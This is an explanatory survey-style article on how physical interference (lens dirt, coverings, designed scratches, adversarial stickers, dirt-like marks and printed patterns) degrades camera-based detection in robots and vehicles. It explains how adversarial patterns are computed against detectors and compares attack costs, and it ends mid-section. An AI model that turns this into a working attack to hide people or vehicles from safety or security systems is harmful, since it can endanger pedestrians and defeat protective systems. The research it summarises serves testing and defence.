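# Physical Interference with Camera-Based Target Recognition in Robots

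## How does a robot recognise a target by camera, and where can the process be disturbed?

In camera-based target recognition, a machine finds an object of interest in a camera image and assigns it to a class, such as "person" or "vehicle". Security robots use it to notice intruders, delivery robots and self-driving cars use it to avoid pedestrians, and some weapons use it to select what they strike. Physical interference is any disturbance of this process that arises in the physical world, such as mud on a lens, a printed pattern on a shirt or a lamp shining into the camera. In a digital attack, by contrast, someone alters pixels after the camera has recorded them. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, consider physical attacks the more realistic threat because the attacker needs to control only the surroundings, not the sensor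 or its data.

Most of the research concerns cars. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey), reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving vehicles. They deliberately excluded other robots because these often have different and simpler sensing. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in a separate survey also titled *SoK* for short, covered ground robots and drones as well as cars. They describe much the same sequence of modules in all three, though cars combine more sensors. Findings about cameras and detectors should therefore apply fairly well to a patrol robot, but less so findings about how a whole car behaves.

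### From light to movement

Suppose a person stands 50 metres in front of a patrol robot. Daylight reflected from the person passes through a protective cover and then the lens, which focuses it on the image sensor, a chip with a grid of light-sensitive cells. Each cell adds up the light that reaches it during a short exposure. In an ordinary colour camera, each cell registers only one colour, so an image signal processor fills in the missing colours. It also adjusts the brightness and smooths out noise, then outputs a new grid of numbers perhaps thirty times a second.

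The stages up to this point are optical and electronic, and later software cannot recover the information they lose. If a smear on the cover scatters the light from the person's legs, the software can only guess at them. The camera's own adjustments can lose more information. When a bright lamp is in the frame, for example, automatic exposure may darken everything else, including the person.

A detector, which is a neural network, then turns the grid of numbers into a short list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, so that later stages deal with one moving person rather than thirty unrelated boxes a second. A planning module uses the tracks to choose an action (follow, stop, steer round, raise an alarm), and a controller converts the action into motor commands.

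Khan and colleagues point out that each module relies on the output of the one before it. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, add that there is little human oversight between the stages, so an error in perception can reach the motors unchecked. The tracker is a partial exception. Zhang and colleagues explain that it tolerates an occasional missed detection because it assumes the person has continued on their last known course. This smoothing can also help an attacker, because it can turn an intermittent error into a steady one.

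Some newer robots combine several of these steps in a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and an instruction directly into movements. Others consult a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes perception as the innermost layer in these robots too, with errors that spread outward to plans and actions.

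### Boxes, scores and the threshold

A detector learns from many thousands of images in which people have marked the objects by hand. Given a new image, it computes features such as edges and textures at many positions and proposes boxes, usually far more than there are objects. Several often cover the same person. The classical remedy is to keep the highest-scoring box and delete those that overlap it heavily. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes a recent detector from the widely used YOLO family of fast detectors. It has one mode that skips this step and another that keeps it for accuracy.

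A detector's confidence score often isn't a true probability, although it looks like one. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), a study of detectors that take a text prompt, describes an object that can score 0.78 under one wording and 0.15 under another. Detectors with a fixed list of classes give more reliable scores on images like those they trained on, but their scores are also best read as a ranking. Someone still has to choose a confidence threshold, the score below which the system discards a detection.

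Lowering the detection threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) reports results for orchard photographs at a threshold of only 0.05. RT-DETR-L found 97% of the apples but produced 5,061 false detections, so fewer than one box in four was right. YOLO11n missed 46 of 1,511 apples and produced 920 false detections. A higher threshold removes many of the false boxes, but also some real apples with low scores. Such errors do little harm in an orchard, but a security robot with a low threshold raises alarms over bushes and coat stands, and one with a high threshold overlooks intruders.

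Designers commonly pick the threshold that best balances precision (the share of boxes that are right) and recall (the share of objects found), as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) proposes a stricter rule, which is to find a threshold at which the detector misses no pedestrian in the foreground and then count the resulting ghost detections per image. Both methods tune the threshold on a particular set of images, so neither guarantees the same performance when conditions change. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tuned a detector on one collection of driving images and tested it on another. At the chosen threshold, it erred mostly by missing objects. Interference also changes the conditions,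 so a silent miss is the first failure to expect, though not the only one.

With a threshold of 0.5, interference can therefore prevent recognition by lowering the score from 0.6 to 0.4, without erasing the person from the image.

Research papers mostly report mean average precision (mAP) instead. To compute it, researchers vary the threshold from high to low, plot precision against recall for each class, take the area under each curve and average over the classes. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the hand-drawn box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The minimum is often 0.5, but the standard mAP also averages over a range of stricter minimums. On COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs, the best detector compared in *YOLO26* (2026) reached 59.9%. Loosely fitting boxes and false detections with high scores also lower this figure,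 so it does not mean that the detector misses four objects in ten.

The mAP score averages over all thresholds, while a deployed machine has to run at a fixed one, as *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) notes. In the apple study, for example, YOLO11n had the highest mAP but did worse than its predecessor YOLOv10n at the fixed threshold. A drop in mAP from 60% to 50% under an attack therefore shows that the attack affects detection, but not whether the robot now misses the person in front of it.

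### How many pixels a person fills

How much disturbance a detection survives depends heavily on how large the object appears. For an idealised camera, in which all light passes through a single point (a pinhole), the relation is simple:

height in pixels = focal length in pixels × object height ÷ distance

The focal length in pixels is the lens's focal length divided by the width of one sensor cell. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall at a distance of 50 m appears 1,000 × 1.7 ÷ 50 = 34 pixels tall. The same person appears 68 pixels tall at 25 m and 17 pixels tall at 100 m. Width shrinks in the same proportion, so the number of pixels on the person falls with the square of the distance.

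Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, calculated how tall people appear in images from two thermal cameras on a test car near Grenoble. At 50 m, an adult of 1.75 m is 28.8 pixels tall on one camera and 40.8 on the other, while a child of 1 m is only 16.5 and 23.3. They chose 50 m because US rules for automatic emergency braking require a car to avoid an impact at about 100 km/h, which takes roughly that distance if the system reacts at once. More than 35% of the people in their test images were 29 pixels tall or less.

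At 50 metres, a person is 34 pixels tall, and the head takes up four or five of them. YOLO-type detectors typically work from grids whose finest cells cover 8 by 8 pixels, so nearly all the evidence that a person is there comes from a column about four cells high and one or two wide. A blur five pixels across merges the head with the shoulders at this distance, but only softens the outline at 10 metres, where the same person is 170 pixels tall. Dirt or defocus at the camera therefore makes the machine lose distant targets first. A printed pattern on clothing, by contrast, becomes less effective with distance, because a print 40 cm high covers just 8 pixels at 50 metres and hardly any of its design survives.

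Older measurements show how steeply detection can worsen with distance. Researchers using the Caltech pedestrian benchmark class people as "near" if they are at least 80 pixels tall (closer than 20 m), "medium" at 30 to 80 pixels (20 to 60 m) and "far" if they are smaller (beyond 60 m). These distances fit a focal length of about 1,000 pixels, as in the example above. *Too Far to See?* (2017) reports that one strong detector of the time had an average miss rate of 3.3% for near pedestrians and 60.5% for medium and far ones. By October 2019, the best miss rates were nearly 0% for near, 23% for medium and 60% for far pedestrians, according to *The Adaptability and Challenges of Autonomous Vehicles to Pedestrians in Urban China* (2020). In surveillance video, *Robustness Analysis of Pedestrian Detectors for Surveillance* (2018) found that accuracy was fairly stable until people shrank to somewhere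 between 40 and 60 pixels.

Those percentages are not a reliable guide to a 2026 detector, but the difficulty remains. *Ultralytics YOLO26* needed a special training procedure to recover very small objects that its baseline missed or boxed badly. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026), which examined how errors vary with distance, describes missed objects that lowering the threshold does not restore, because the detector produced no weak score for them.

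### Sorting interference by place and by aim

Interference can enter the chain in the scene, at the camera's lens or cover, or as a signal (light, sound or radio waves) that acts on the sensor from a distance. The entry point largely determines what access the attacker needs. Interference can also be classified by its aim, as denial, which removes information so that the robot cannot see, or deception, which supplies false information so that it sees wrongly. Each combination of entry point and aim has everyday examples, most of which involve no attacker.

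| | Denial | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Scene-side | An open umbrella hides a pedestrian | A life-size cardboard figure passes for a person |
| Camera-side | Mud covers the lens | A spider on the cover, huge and out of focus, sets off an alarm |
| Signal | Low sun dazzles the camera | Lens flare from a street lamp looks like a second lamp |

Published schemes divide the field in similar ways. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) separates attacks that change the object from attacks that disturb the camera's imaging. The division by aim resembles one in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy distinguishes attacks on a system's availability from attacks on its integrity.

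A detector can miss a target because of deception as well as denial. An adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make a model misread the image, can deceive a detector into missing its wearer even though the camera records that wearer in perfect focus. The distinction matters for defence because a simple check may catch the visibly poor image caused by denial, such as mud on the lens, whereas a patch leaves the image quality good.

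The appearance of the damage also doesn't reveal its cause. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests eight camera attacks, including three kinds of blur that imitate dust or dirt on the lens and four kinds of motion blur modelled on sound waves that disturb a camera's stabiliser. The detector receives blurred images in all seven cases, but a wiper helps only against the dirt. Projected images fall between attacks on the scene and attacks on the signal. A picture projected onto a wall changes the scene, but the attacker needs a light source, a line of sight and dim surroundings, much as for other signal attacks.

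### What an attacker has to know and spend

Security researchers also classify attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, and can calculate, pixel by pixel, which changes would lower the score most. This takes training in machine learning and a computer with a good graphics card, but the physical product may be a cheap print. Anyone can download common detectors, though it is hard to tell from outside how closely the detector in a given security robot matches a public one.

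In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's inner workings. One approach is to submit many trial images and watch how the output changes, which requires repeated access to the system or to a copy that answers queries. Wei and colleagues report that one method cut the number of queries for face recognition from thousands to dozens. The other approach is to compute the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. This requires no access to the target, but Zhang and colleagues observe that black-box variants are usually weaker. Definitions of the intermediate "grey-box" attack differ between surveys. Wei and colleagues use the term for attacks with partial knowledge of the target, while Guesmi and colleagues use it for transfer from one model to another.

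These terms were developed for computed attacks, but someone who hangs a coat over a camera has formally also made a black-box attack. This takes no skill, no computer and almost no money, but the person must get within arm's reach of the machine. Signal attacks work without touch but may require special equipment and careful aim. Zhang and colleagues judge that sound-based interference requires close range and precise alignment, and suffers from background noise and shielding. Khan and colleagues conclude that manipulating physical objects is the more accessible class of attack, and that black-box methods are largely confined to cameras, whereas published attacks on lidar (laser scanners) and radar rely on inside knowledge of the system.

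### What counts as a success

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempts that produce the intended error. This rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Wei and colleagues cite a success rate of 97.5% for a pattern on the road surface that misled a lane-keeping system. Each attempt was a whole driving scene, and there were 80 scenes. Other studies count each video frame as an attempt.

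Success rates per frame and per trial can differ enormously. If a pattern hides a person in 90% of frames, at thirty frames a second, and the frames are independent, the chance of a full second without a detection is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. Real frames are not independent, because neighbouring ones look alike and misses cluster, so the true rate for one-second trials will lie between 4% and 90%. Scoring by trial can also make an attack look more successful. A false "person" that appears in one frame out of ten would, if frames were independent, appear at least once in 96% of one-second trials. A fair rate also excludes people the detector would have missed without the attack, which at 50 metres may be quite a few.

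### The same blindness, safe or dangerous

An error in a list of boxes causes harm only when a machine acts on it. The central point of Zhang and colleagues' survey is that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee harm at the level of the system. A patch that creates a false obstacle leads to braking, and one that hides a real obstacle leads to a collision, but their analysis assumes in both cases that the vehicle relies only on its camera and that the error concerns something nearby. To hide an object, the attacker must also sustain the error over many frames. Of the 59 attacks on detection or localisation in their tables, researchers had tested only 4 against sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate. The other 55 were untested against it and may still work.

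The robot's next action depends on the default its designers chose. Two delivery robots with the same camera, detector and mud on the lens can behave differently. If a robot moves only while its software confirms clear ground ahead, it stops, which makes it fail-safe. A robot that moves unless the detector reports an obstacle is fail-dangerous, because the detector finds no obstacles in an image of mud and returns an empty list, so the robot drives on. A blocked camera and an empty street produce the same empty list, so this second kind of robot needs a separate check that its camera works.

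Stopping can also do harm. A car that halts on a motorway is a hazard, and a drone in flight cannot simply stop. A security robot that freezes under a blanket endangers no passer-by, but it no longer guards the building. What a system does by default when it recognises nothing matters most in an autonomous weapon system, which, once activated by a person, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A weapon that fires only at what it recognises as a military vehicle will not fire if its camera is blinded, but one that fires at anything in an area except what it recognises as a civilian can then fire at civilians too.

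## What does a covered, dirty or scratched lens do to recognition?

The damage dirt does to a picture depends on how far the dirt is from the lens. If a camera's aperture (the opening that admits light) is 2 mm wide, a 1 mm speck right on it covers (1/2)² = 25% of its area. Light from every part of the scene passes through the whole opening, so every pixel loses 25% of its light. The picture becomes a quarter darker, but nothing in it disappears. Automatic exposure can usually compensate for a loss of that size.

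Many robots have a protective cover some way in front of the lens, and the same matter behaves differently there. Light from a distant point reaches the camera as a parallel bundle as wide as the aperture. Bundles from different directions cross the cover in different places, so a blot on the cover blocks some directions and spares the rest. In the idealised case of a round, opaque blot and small angles, two widths describe its shadow in the image:

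width of the fully dark core = (blot width − aperture width) ÷ distance

width at which the shadow has faded out = (blot width + aperture width) ÷ distance

A 5 mm blot 20 mm in front of a 2 mm aperture casts a shadow with a dark core (5 − 2) ÷ 20 = 0.15 radians wide, or about 9 degrees. The whole shadow, including its soft edge, is (5 + 2) ÷ 20 = 0.35 radians wide, or about 20 degrees. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, as in the earlier example, the core is about 150 pixels across. A person 1.7 m tall fits inside the core at any distance beyond about 11 m. At 5 m the person is as tall as the whole shadow, and any closer the head and feet stick out of it. A 1 mm speck on the same cover produces no dark core because it is narrower than the aperture. It dims a soft patch by at most 25%.

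NASA Tech Briefs' *Model of Image Artifacts From Dust Particles* (2008) describes a model by Reg Willson of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory that uses the same geometry. Each pixel loses the fraction of its cone of light that a dust particle blocks, and the resulting dark spot takes the shape of the aperture, regardless of the particle's shape. The computed spots resembled those in photographs of a white target taken at three aperture settings.

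Willson left out the light that dirt adds. Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, included it:

recorded brightness = scene brightness × share of light transmitted + light scattered by the dirt

Suppose a coat has a brightness of 40 and the wall behind it 60. A greasy film that transmits half the light and scatters in another 50 units turns these values into 70 and 80. The wall was 50% brighter than the coat and is now only 14% brighter. The scattered light comes from all the surroundings, including parts outside the frame, so a film that does little harm on a dull day can wash out the picture when the sun is low. Still, Gu and colleagues computed clean pictures from pictures taken through dirty lenses, which is possible because fine detail survives wherever some light gets through.

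### Coverings, droplets and films

A bag over the camera or a thick coat of paint on the lens blocks the whole view. The frame turns black or plain grey, and changing the confidence threshold can't recover the target. A partial covering hides part of the view and leaves the rest sharp, so the robot may work normally until someone steps into the hidden part.

Water bends light as well as blocking it. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of sensors for railway crossings, describes raindrops that blur parts of the image. Snow and ice can build up until they block the camera's view completely, and condensation adds blur, shadows and distortion. Condensation and thin films affect the whole frame. They rarely hide a nearby person, but like any blur they prevent the machine from recognizing distant targets.

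Cracks and scratches have a different effect because the lens material stays transparent. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, note that a camera with a broken lens still delivers images, but with an extra line or a more complicated pattern across them.

### What controlled tests have found

Ceccarelli and Secci listed the ways each part of a car's camera can fail. For the lens, these include dirt, sand, rain, ice, condensation and breakage. They simulated the camera failures in 130 configurations on street images from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and ran six detectors on the results. Some failures clearly reduced detection, while others made almost no difference. They also fed the altered images to a simulated self-driving car, which misbehaved in ways it did not with clean images. They found no reference data for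 estimating how risky each failure is in practice, so their work is more informative about the effects of dirt than about how often those effects occur.

*Deep learning*, a survey of how surroundings and cameras affect images, describes an older experiment in which researchers laid dirty-lens patterns over pictures that each showed one of 100 everyday objects. In the severe cases, Amazon's and Microsoft's recognition services included the right answer in their five best guesses less than 1% of the time. Blur reduced accuracy just as much.

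Son, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Camera Recognition Performance under Blockage Using Virtual Test Drive Toolchain*, pointed a real camera from a self-driving system at a large screen in a dark room. The screen showed road scenes with pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles, an animal and a traffic signal. They drew dust over the scenes in three colours, at densities from 5% to 70% of the picture. The camera's software had no training on dirty images. From 77,400 readings of its scores, they estimated how much each factor contributed. Dust density accounted for 60% of the total, followed by object type (18%), dust colour (15%) and whether the object was light or dark (7%).

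Black dust did less harm than grey or yellow dust. Son and colleagues suggest that this is because black dust resembles night scenes, which the software was trained on. That explanation is plausible but untested, and if it is right, the ranking depends on this camera's software. The dust was also only an image on a screen, so it could not scatter sunlight into the lens as pale dust does outdoors.

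Baris, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automotive DNN-Based Object Detection in the Presence of Lens Obstruction*, studied lens obstruction combined with video compression. Cars with many sensors produce more data than their wiring can carry, so manufacturers may have to compress camera images before they reach a detector. On clean images, vehicle detection stayed stable even when compression shrank the data seventyfold. When a simulated lens obstruction was added, accuracy fell by 7% to 90%. Training the detector on obstructed and compressed images improved performance by up to 35%, but the loss still reached 90% when more than 80% of the pixels were affected. A patrol robot that sends compressed video to a remote computer has the same two problems, so testing its compression on clean video would reveal little about how well it copes with a dirty camera.

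*Investigating the Impact of Environmental Factors on Autonomous Vehicle Sensors* (2025), from Széchenyi István University in Győr, Hungary, compared detectors on 558 images from a drive around the campus, with droplets, mud and sun flare added by software at five levels each. YOLOv10 had the best precision overall, while YOLOv12 sometimes found more objects under heavy mud or glare. The researchers set the droplet and mud levels through a probability, which in their image-editing library normally decides how many images receive the effect, so these levels may reflect how often the camera was dirty more than how dirty it was.

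Their larger study, *Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination* (2026), avoids this problem. A driving simulator produced 7,288 clean images of six street scenes and ten versions of each with increasing amounts of mud, for a total of about 72,880 muddy images. The researchers defined the contamination level as the share of pixels whose brightness differed from the clean image by more than a set amount. This measure includes thin smears as well as opaque mud, so a level of 12% does not mean that mud blocked 12% of the view.

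They ran six families of detectors, most in several sizes, without retraining them. They measured the damage by averaging the relative losses in four scores (mAP at an overlap of 0.5, mAP averaged over stricter overlaps, recall, and F1, which balances precision against recall). All six families got worse as the mud increased. The smallest models declined most, although they did well on clean images. Medium-sized models were almost as robust as the largest. YOLO11 held up best across contamination levels, and YOLOv8-Worldv2, which takes its list of classes as text, gained less robustness from extra size than the others did.

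The finding about small models matters because a battery-powered robot with a modest processor is likely to run one. Someone who chooses a detector by its benchmark score on clean photographs could easily pick one that fails with only a little mud on the lens.

### Gradual on average, sudden for one person

The decline in the Győr study was mostly gradual, but at around 12% contamination several families dropped more sharply than at slightly lower or higher levels. The random mud also happened to lie closer to the centre of the image at that level. The researchers conclude that central mud does more damage, which makes sense for a camera facing down a road, since distant traffic tends to appear near the middle. But the evidence is only that the sharper drop and the more central mud occurred at the same contamination level. A direct test would move the same blot from the edge to the centre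 and keep everything else fixed.

*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested four recent detectors on everyday photographs with other kinds of image damage, at increasing levels of severity. For most types of damage, mAP also fell steadily as severity rose. Damage that breaks up shapes and structure generally did more harm than damage that only makes a picture look worse.

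These curves are smooth partly because they average over thousands of objects, and the detector loses each one at a different point. A robot can lose a single person abruptly, because the detection box disappears as soon as the confidence score falls below the threshold.

Movement has a similar effect. Suppose a robot stands still with the 5 mm blot on its cover while someone walks across its view at 1.4 metres a second. At a distance of 10 m, the blot's dark core is 1.5 m wide and hides the walker for about a second, a gap that a tracker may bridge. At 50 m, the same blot's core is 7.5 m wide and hides the walker for more than five seconds, so the robot loses them completely.

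None of these studies compares mud, water and ice at equal coverage, so any ranking of contaminants rests partly on optics. Anything that blocks the view in every direction is worst, followed by opaque matter on a cover in the part of the view where targets appear. A film or a mist of droplets is less harmful but reduces range and contrast, and a single speck close to the aperture has almost no effect. The numbers come mostly from simulated dirt. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a toolkit for testing how robots locate themselves by camera, draws dirt as dark spots with soft edges, and *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) imitates a film of water by blurring the image at three strengths. Both simulations fit the optics reasonably well, but neither includes low sun on real dried mud.

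### Marks designed to mislead

Dirt removes image information at random, but a mark on the lens can be designed to exploit the model's weaknesses. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a mostly translucent sticker that, when placed on the lens, made a classifier (a model that gives the whole image one label) mistake objects for a class of the attacker's choice. The sticker is far too close to be in focus, which limits the attacker to patterns of faint, soft blots, one for each dot on the sticker. The attacker has to find an arrangement of these blots that misleads the model whatever the camera is pointed at.

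Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues extended the idea to object detectors in *The Translucent Patch*. They point out that a printed patch has to go on every object the attacker wants to hide, whereas a patch on the lens requires no access to the objects. However, a sticker is conspicuous because it leaves the same marks in every frame, and a technician who finds an unfamiliar sheet on a lens will remove it.

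Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AdvLensPolluter*, therefore made their marks look like mud spots, stains and raindrops. In tests with both digital and physical marks, the marks reduced detection of a chosen type of object, such as stop signs, by more than 60% and had little effect on other objects, such as cars. This selectivity distinguishes the attack from a handful of mud. An operator who sees the machine detect cars as usual has little reason to suspect the smudge on its lens. In the previous section's terms, the attack is a form of deception, although it looks like accidental denial.

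### Scratches that act only under bright light

He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, designed SLASH, an attack that uses one or a few small scratches on the lens or its cover. The scratches have almost no effect most of the time, but when light from a compact bright source such as a headlamp hits one, the scratch scatters some of it into a streak across the image. By day, sun glinting off the target vehicle's bodywork can have the same effect. Because the light comes from that vehicle, the streak follows it through the image.

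The attack is meant to distort distance estimates. A single image does not determine an object's distance, because a small car nearby can look like a large one farther off. Models that estimate depth from one camera therefore rely on learned cues, such as outlines, shading and the place where an object meets the ground. A bright streak near the vehicle disturbs these cues, and the model cannot identify it as a lens artifact.

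He and colleagues assume an attacker who can reach the camera unobserved once, for example while the vehicle is parked or being serviced, and who then leaves without touching the electronics or software. Beforehand, the attacker needs an approximate description of the camera and the type of model it feeds, and tests scratch patterns in simulation on a substitute model. The attacker cannot change the scratches later, so one pattern has to work for every encounter.

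They first added computed streaks to 892 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings with distances measured by lidar. In the strongest cases, both at night, one depth model placed the target vehicles 32% nearer and another placed them 36% farther away. For a car 20 m away, those shifts are about 6 m and 7 m. The weakest combination of model, lighting and direction gave a shift of about 5%. Random scratches shifted the estimates by at most 8% on average, so the streaks' design accounts for most of the effect, though ordinary wear evidently does some harm too.

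Real attackers cannot choose the vehicles their victim will meet. When He and colleagues tested scratches on scenes and vehicles not used to design them, seen from similar angles and distances, the scratches kept 24% to 92% of their effect, depending on the model and conditions.

Scratches affected three 3D object detectors less than the depth models, shifting their distance estimates by at most 8.5%. The detectors missed 6–8% of the vehicles they had found in the clean images by day, and fewer than 1% at night. These low losses are due as much to the aim of the attack as to the strength of the detectors, because He and colleagues penalised any scratch pattern that made the target disappear. At night, scratches designed for depth models caused the detectors to miss between 13% and 52% of the vehicles. An attacker trying to hide vehicles would therefore probably cause more misses than the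 main results suggest.

For the physical tests, He and colleagues mounted two cameras one above the other, one behind a scratched cover and the other behind a clean one, and filmed the same white car. Acrylic and glass covers gave similar results. The scratches were taken from the nuScenes simulations and not tuned to the test site. With the car parked, the largest reported shifts in its estimated distance were about 11% nearer by day and 17% farther at night. When the headlights pointed straight at the cameras, the one behind the scratched cover failed to detect the car at all and the other missed it in 6% of cases, though high beams blinded both.

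In a second test, the car drove towards the cameras. The effect was strongest at 15 to 30 m. In the most extreme case, the clean camera put the car at about 20 m and the camera with the scratched cover put it at about 26 m. A control run at night, with the same scratched cover but the car's lights off, supports the explanation. The average shift was 0.1% for one model and 1.6% for the other, and neither camera lost the car.

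One weakness of these measurements is that the clean camera's estimate served as the true distance. Even when both covers were clean, the cameras' estimates differed by 3% to 6% at night, though the largest shifts were several times that.

A second viewpoint did not solve the problem. He and colleagues put a scratched cover over one half of a commercial stereo camera, which calculates distance by matching points between two images. In the area of the streak, the camera measured a continuous surface about 2 m away, when the real surface was 21 m away. A robot relying on this measurement would detect a nearby obstacle that did not exist.

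Several conditions limit the attack. It needs a compact bright light that lines up with the scratch, and it fails when streaks from too many lights cover the target and obscure the designed pattern. Misjudging the gap between the scratch and the lens considerably changes the length of the streak. He and colleagues did not test cameras behind a windscreen, and their experiments end at the distance estimate, without testing a vehicle that brakes or steers in response. In a system that also measures distance by lidar or radar, the result would depend on how much weight the system gives the camera.

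### Crude covering and designed marks compared

All the attacks in this section require someone to touch the camera or its cover. They differ in what the attacker has to know and how long the interference is likely to go unnoticed.

| Interference | Knowledge and cost | Ease of discovery | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque covering | No knowledge, almost free | Obvious on the machine and in its images | Recognition stops |
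| Mud on part of the cover | No knowledge, almost free | Visible, but looks accidental | Targets behind the mud disappear |
| Translucent sticker | A model to design against, and a print | Visible on the lens and in every frame | Objects get a wrong label or no box |
| Dirt-like marks (Xu and colleagues) | A model to design against, cheap materials | Looks like ordinary dirt | One type of object disappears, others stay |
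| Designed scratches (He and colleagues) | Approximate data on camera and model, cheap materials | Looks like wear, and shows in the image only under bright light | Distances shift, and some targets disappear |

Anyone close enough to scratch a lens could also cover it with a bag, so a designed mark is worth the effort only to someone who wants the robot to keep running and make a particular mistake. A bag is enough to stop a fail-safe robot, though its operator will soon notice. On a fail-dangerous robot, a handful of mud can do as much harm as a pattern that took days to compute. Designed marks become more attractive when a robot checks for blocked cameras, because the check may accept a slightly smudged image.

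A mark on a camera also affects only that robot. To mislead ten patrol robots, an attacker has to reach ten cameras, whereas a pattern on a shirt can be seen by every camera the wearer passes.

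## How can the look of an object hide it from a detector?

A person's or vehicle's appearance can prevent detection in three ways. Ordinary concealment, such as a hedge or a net, keeps identifying features out of the picture. The other two ways leave the object in plain view. It may look unlike the examples in the model's training images, or it may carry a computed pattern that exploits how a particular model turns image features into a score.

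Ordinary concealment requires no knowledge of the model because it blocks light that any model would need. Making an object look unfamiliar requires hardly any such knowledge. Detectors learn from photographs that mostly show people upright and vehicles uncovered, so anyone can guess what these photographs lack. US Marines did this in a test of a detector, and air crews may have done the same when they laid tyres on parked aircraft. But the guess may be wrong, and nobody can check it beforehand without access to the model.

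### Plain coverings and random patterns

Much of the evidence on uncomputed disguises comes from studies that use them as a comparison for computed ones. *AdvTiles* (2026) describes a test in which people wore camouflage clothing indoors and outdoors. Ordinary camouflage hid almost nobody from the person detector, while a computed version had a success rate above 90% at most viewing angles. Ordinary camouflage imitates a particular background, and in a corridor the wearer's head, arms and legs are still visible in their usual places.

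A camouflage uniform may work better against detectors in the woods. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, cites work by Van der Burg and colleagues in which standard detectors gave a fair indication of how easily people spot a camouflaged figure. A uniform that matches its surroundings therefore probably makes the wearer harder for both people and detectors to spot.

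Simply covering part of an object can also have a large effect. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, pasted patches onto the roofs of cars in aerial images. A computed patch lowered mAP from 56% to 6%, a drop of 50 points. A patch of random colours, made without any knowledge of the detector, lowered it to 20%, a drop of 36 points.

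A covering can also make an object easier to detect. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, on computer-generated views of vehicles from above. One model missed much of the featureless body of a box truck. A plain grey square on the roof made the model trace the truck more accurately in 96% of the images, apparently because any object there counted as evidence of a vehicle.

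### Computing a pattern against a model

A pattern of 256 by 256 dots, with three colour values for each dot, has 196,608 adjustable numbers. Trying combinations at random would take too long to be practical, but a white-box attacker can calculate how to adjust all the numbers at once.

A pattern fitted to one photograph tends to fail in the next, because the distance, angle and light have changed. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced. It optimises the average result over many random views. With the two penalties that Woo and Lee use, the task is to choose the pattern P that minimises

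average over random views v of S(P, v) + a × U(P) + b × R(P)

Here S is the detector's highest score for the object in view v when the object carries the pattern. U measures how far the pattern's colours are from those a printer can produce. R measures roughness by adding up the colour differences between neighbouring dots. The weights a and b set how much these two penalties count.

In each step of the optimisation, the program picks a photograph, a distance, an angle and a brightness at random. It shrinks, turns and shades the current pattern to match, then lays it on the object in the photograph. The detector processes the picture, and the program takes the highest score among the boxes on that object, say 0.83, and adds the penalties. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how a slight change in each dot's colour would change the total. It shifts each dot's colour a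 little in the direction that lowers the total.

After this step, the score in that view might be 0.82. The next step uses a different photograph and view, and may undo some of the gain. After thousands of steps, the pattern contains mainly features that lower the score in most views. The network stays fixed throughout. Training a detector uses the same backward calculation, but to change the network instead of the images.

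Besides making the pattern printable, the penalties can make it more effective. Woo and Lee varied the roughness penalty for strips laid around a car. The strips reduced the detector's scores by an average of 33% with no penalty, 81% with a moderate one, and 47% with a very heavy one, which left the strips almost uniform in colour. A likely reason for the initial gain is that fine detail disappears when the car is small in the image, so optimising that detail has little effect.

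Instead of using the usual list of printable colours, Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it. The printed colours were 46% less vivid than the requested ones. The researchers compared a pattern restricted to these duller colours with one made in the same way from a generic, evenly spaced set. Over three repetitions, the pattern in measured colours was clearly stronger against three of six standard segmentation models and weaker against two of four detectors. Neither the vividness nor the number of colours explained the difference.

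Averaging over views weakens a pattern much more. Shrestha and colleagues used 24 images to compare patterns made for a single image with a general pattern that had to work on every vehicle. None of these patterns had to be printable. Every single-image pattern succeeded, and together they erased 47% of the vehicle pixels *outside* the area they covered. The general pattern succeeded in 58% of the images and erased only 6.5% of those pixels. A printable general pattern succeeded in 42% and erased 3%. A picture of a detector failing is therefore weak evidence unless the pattern also had to work in other views.

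### From a sticker to a whole body

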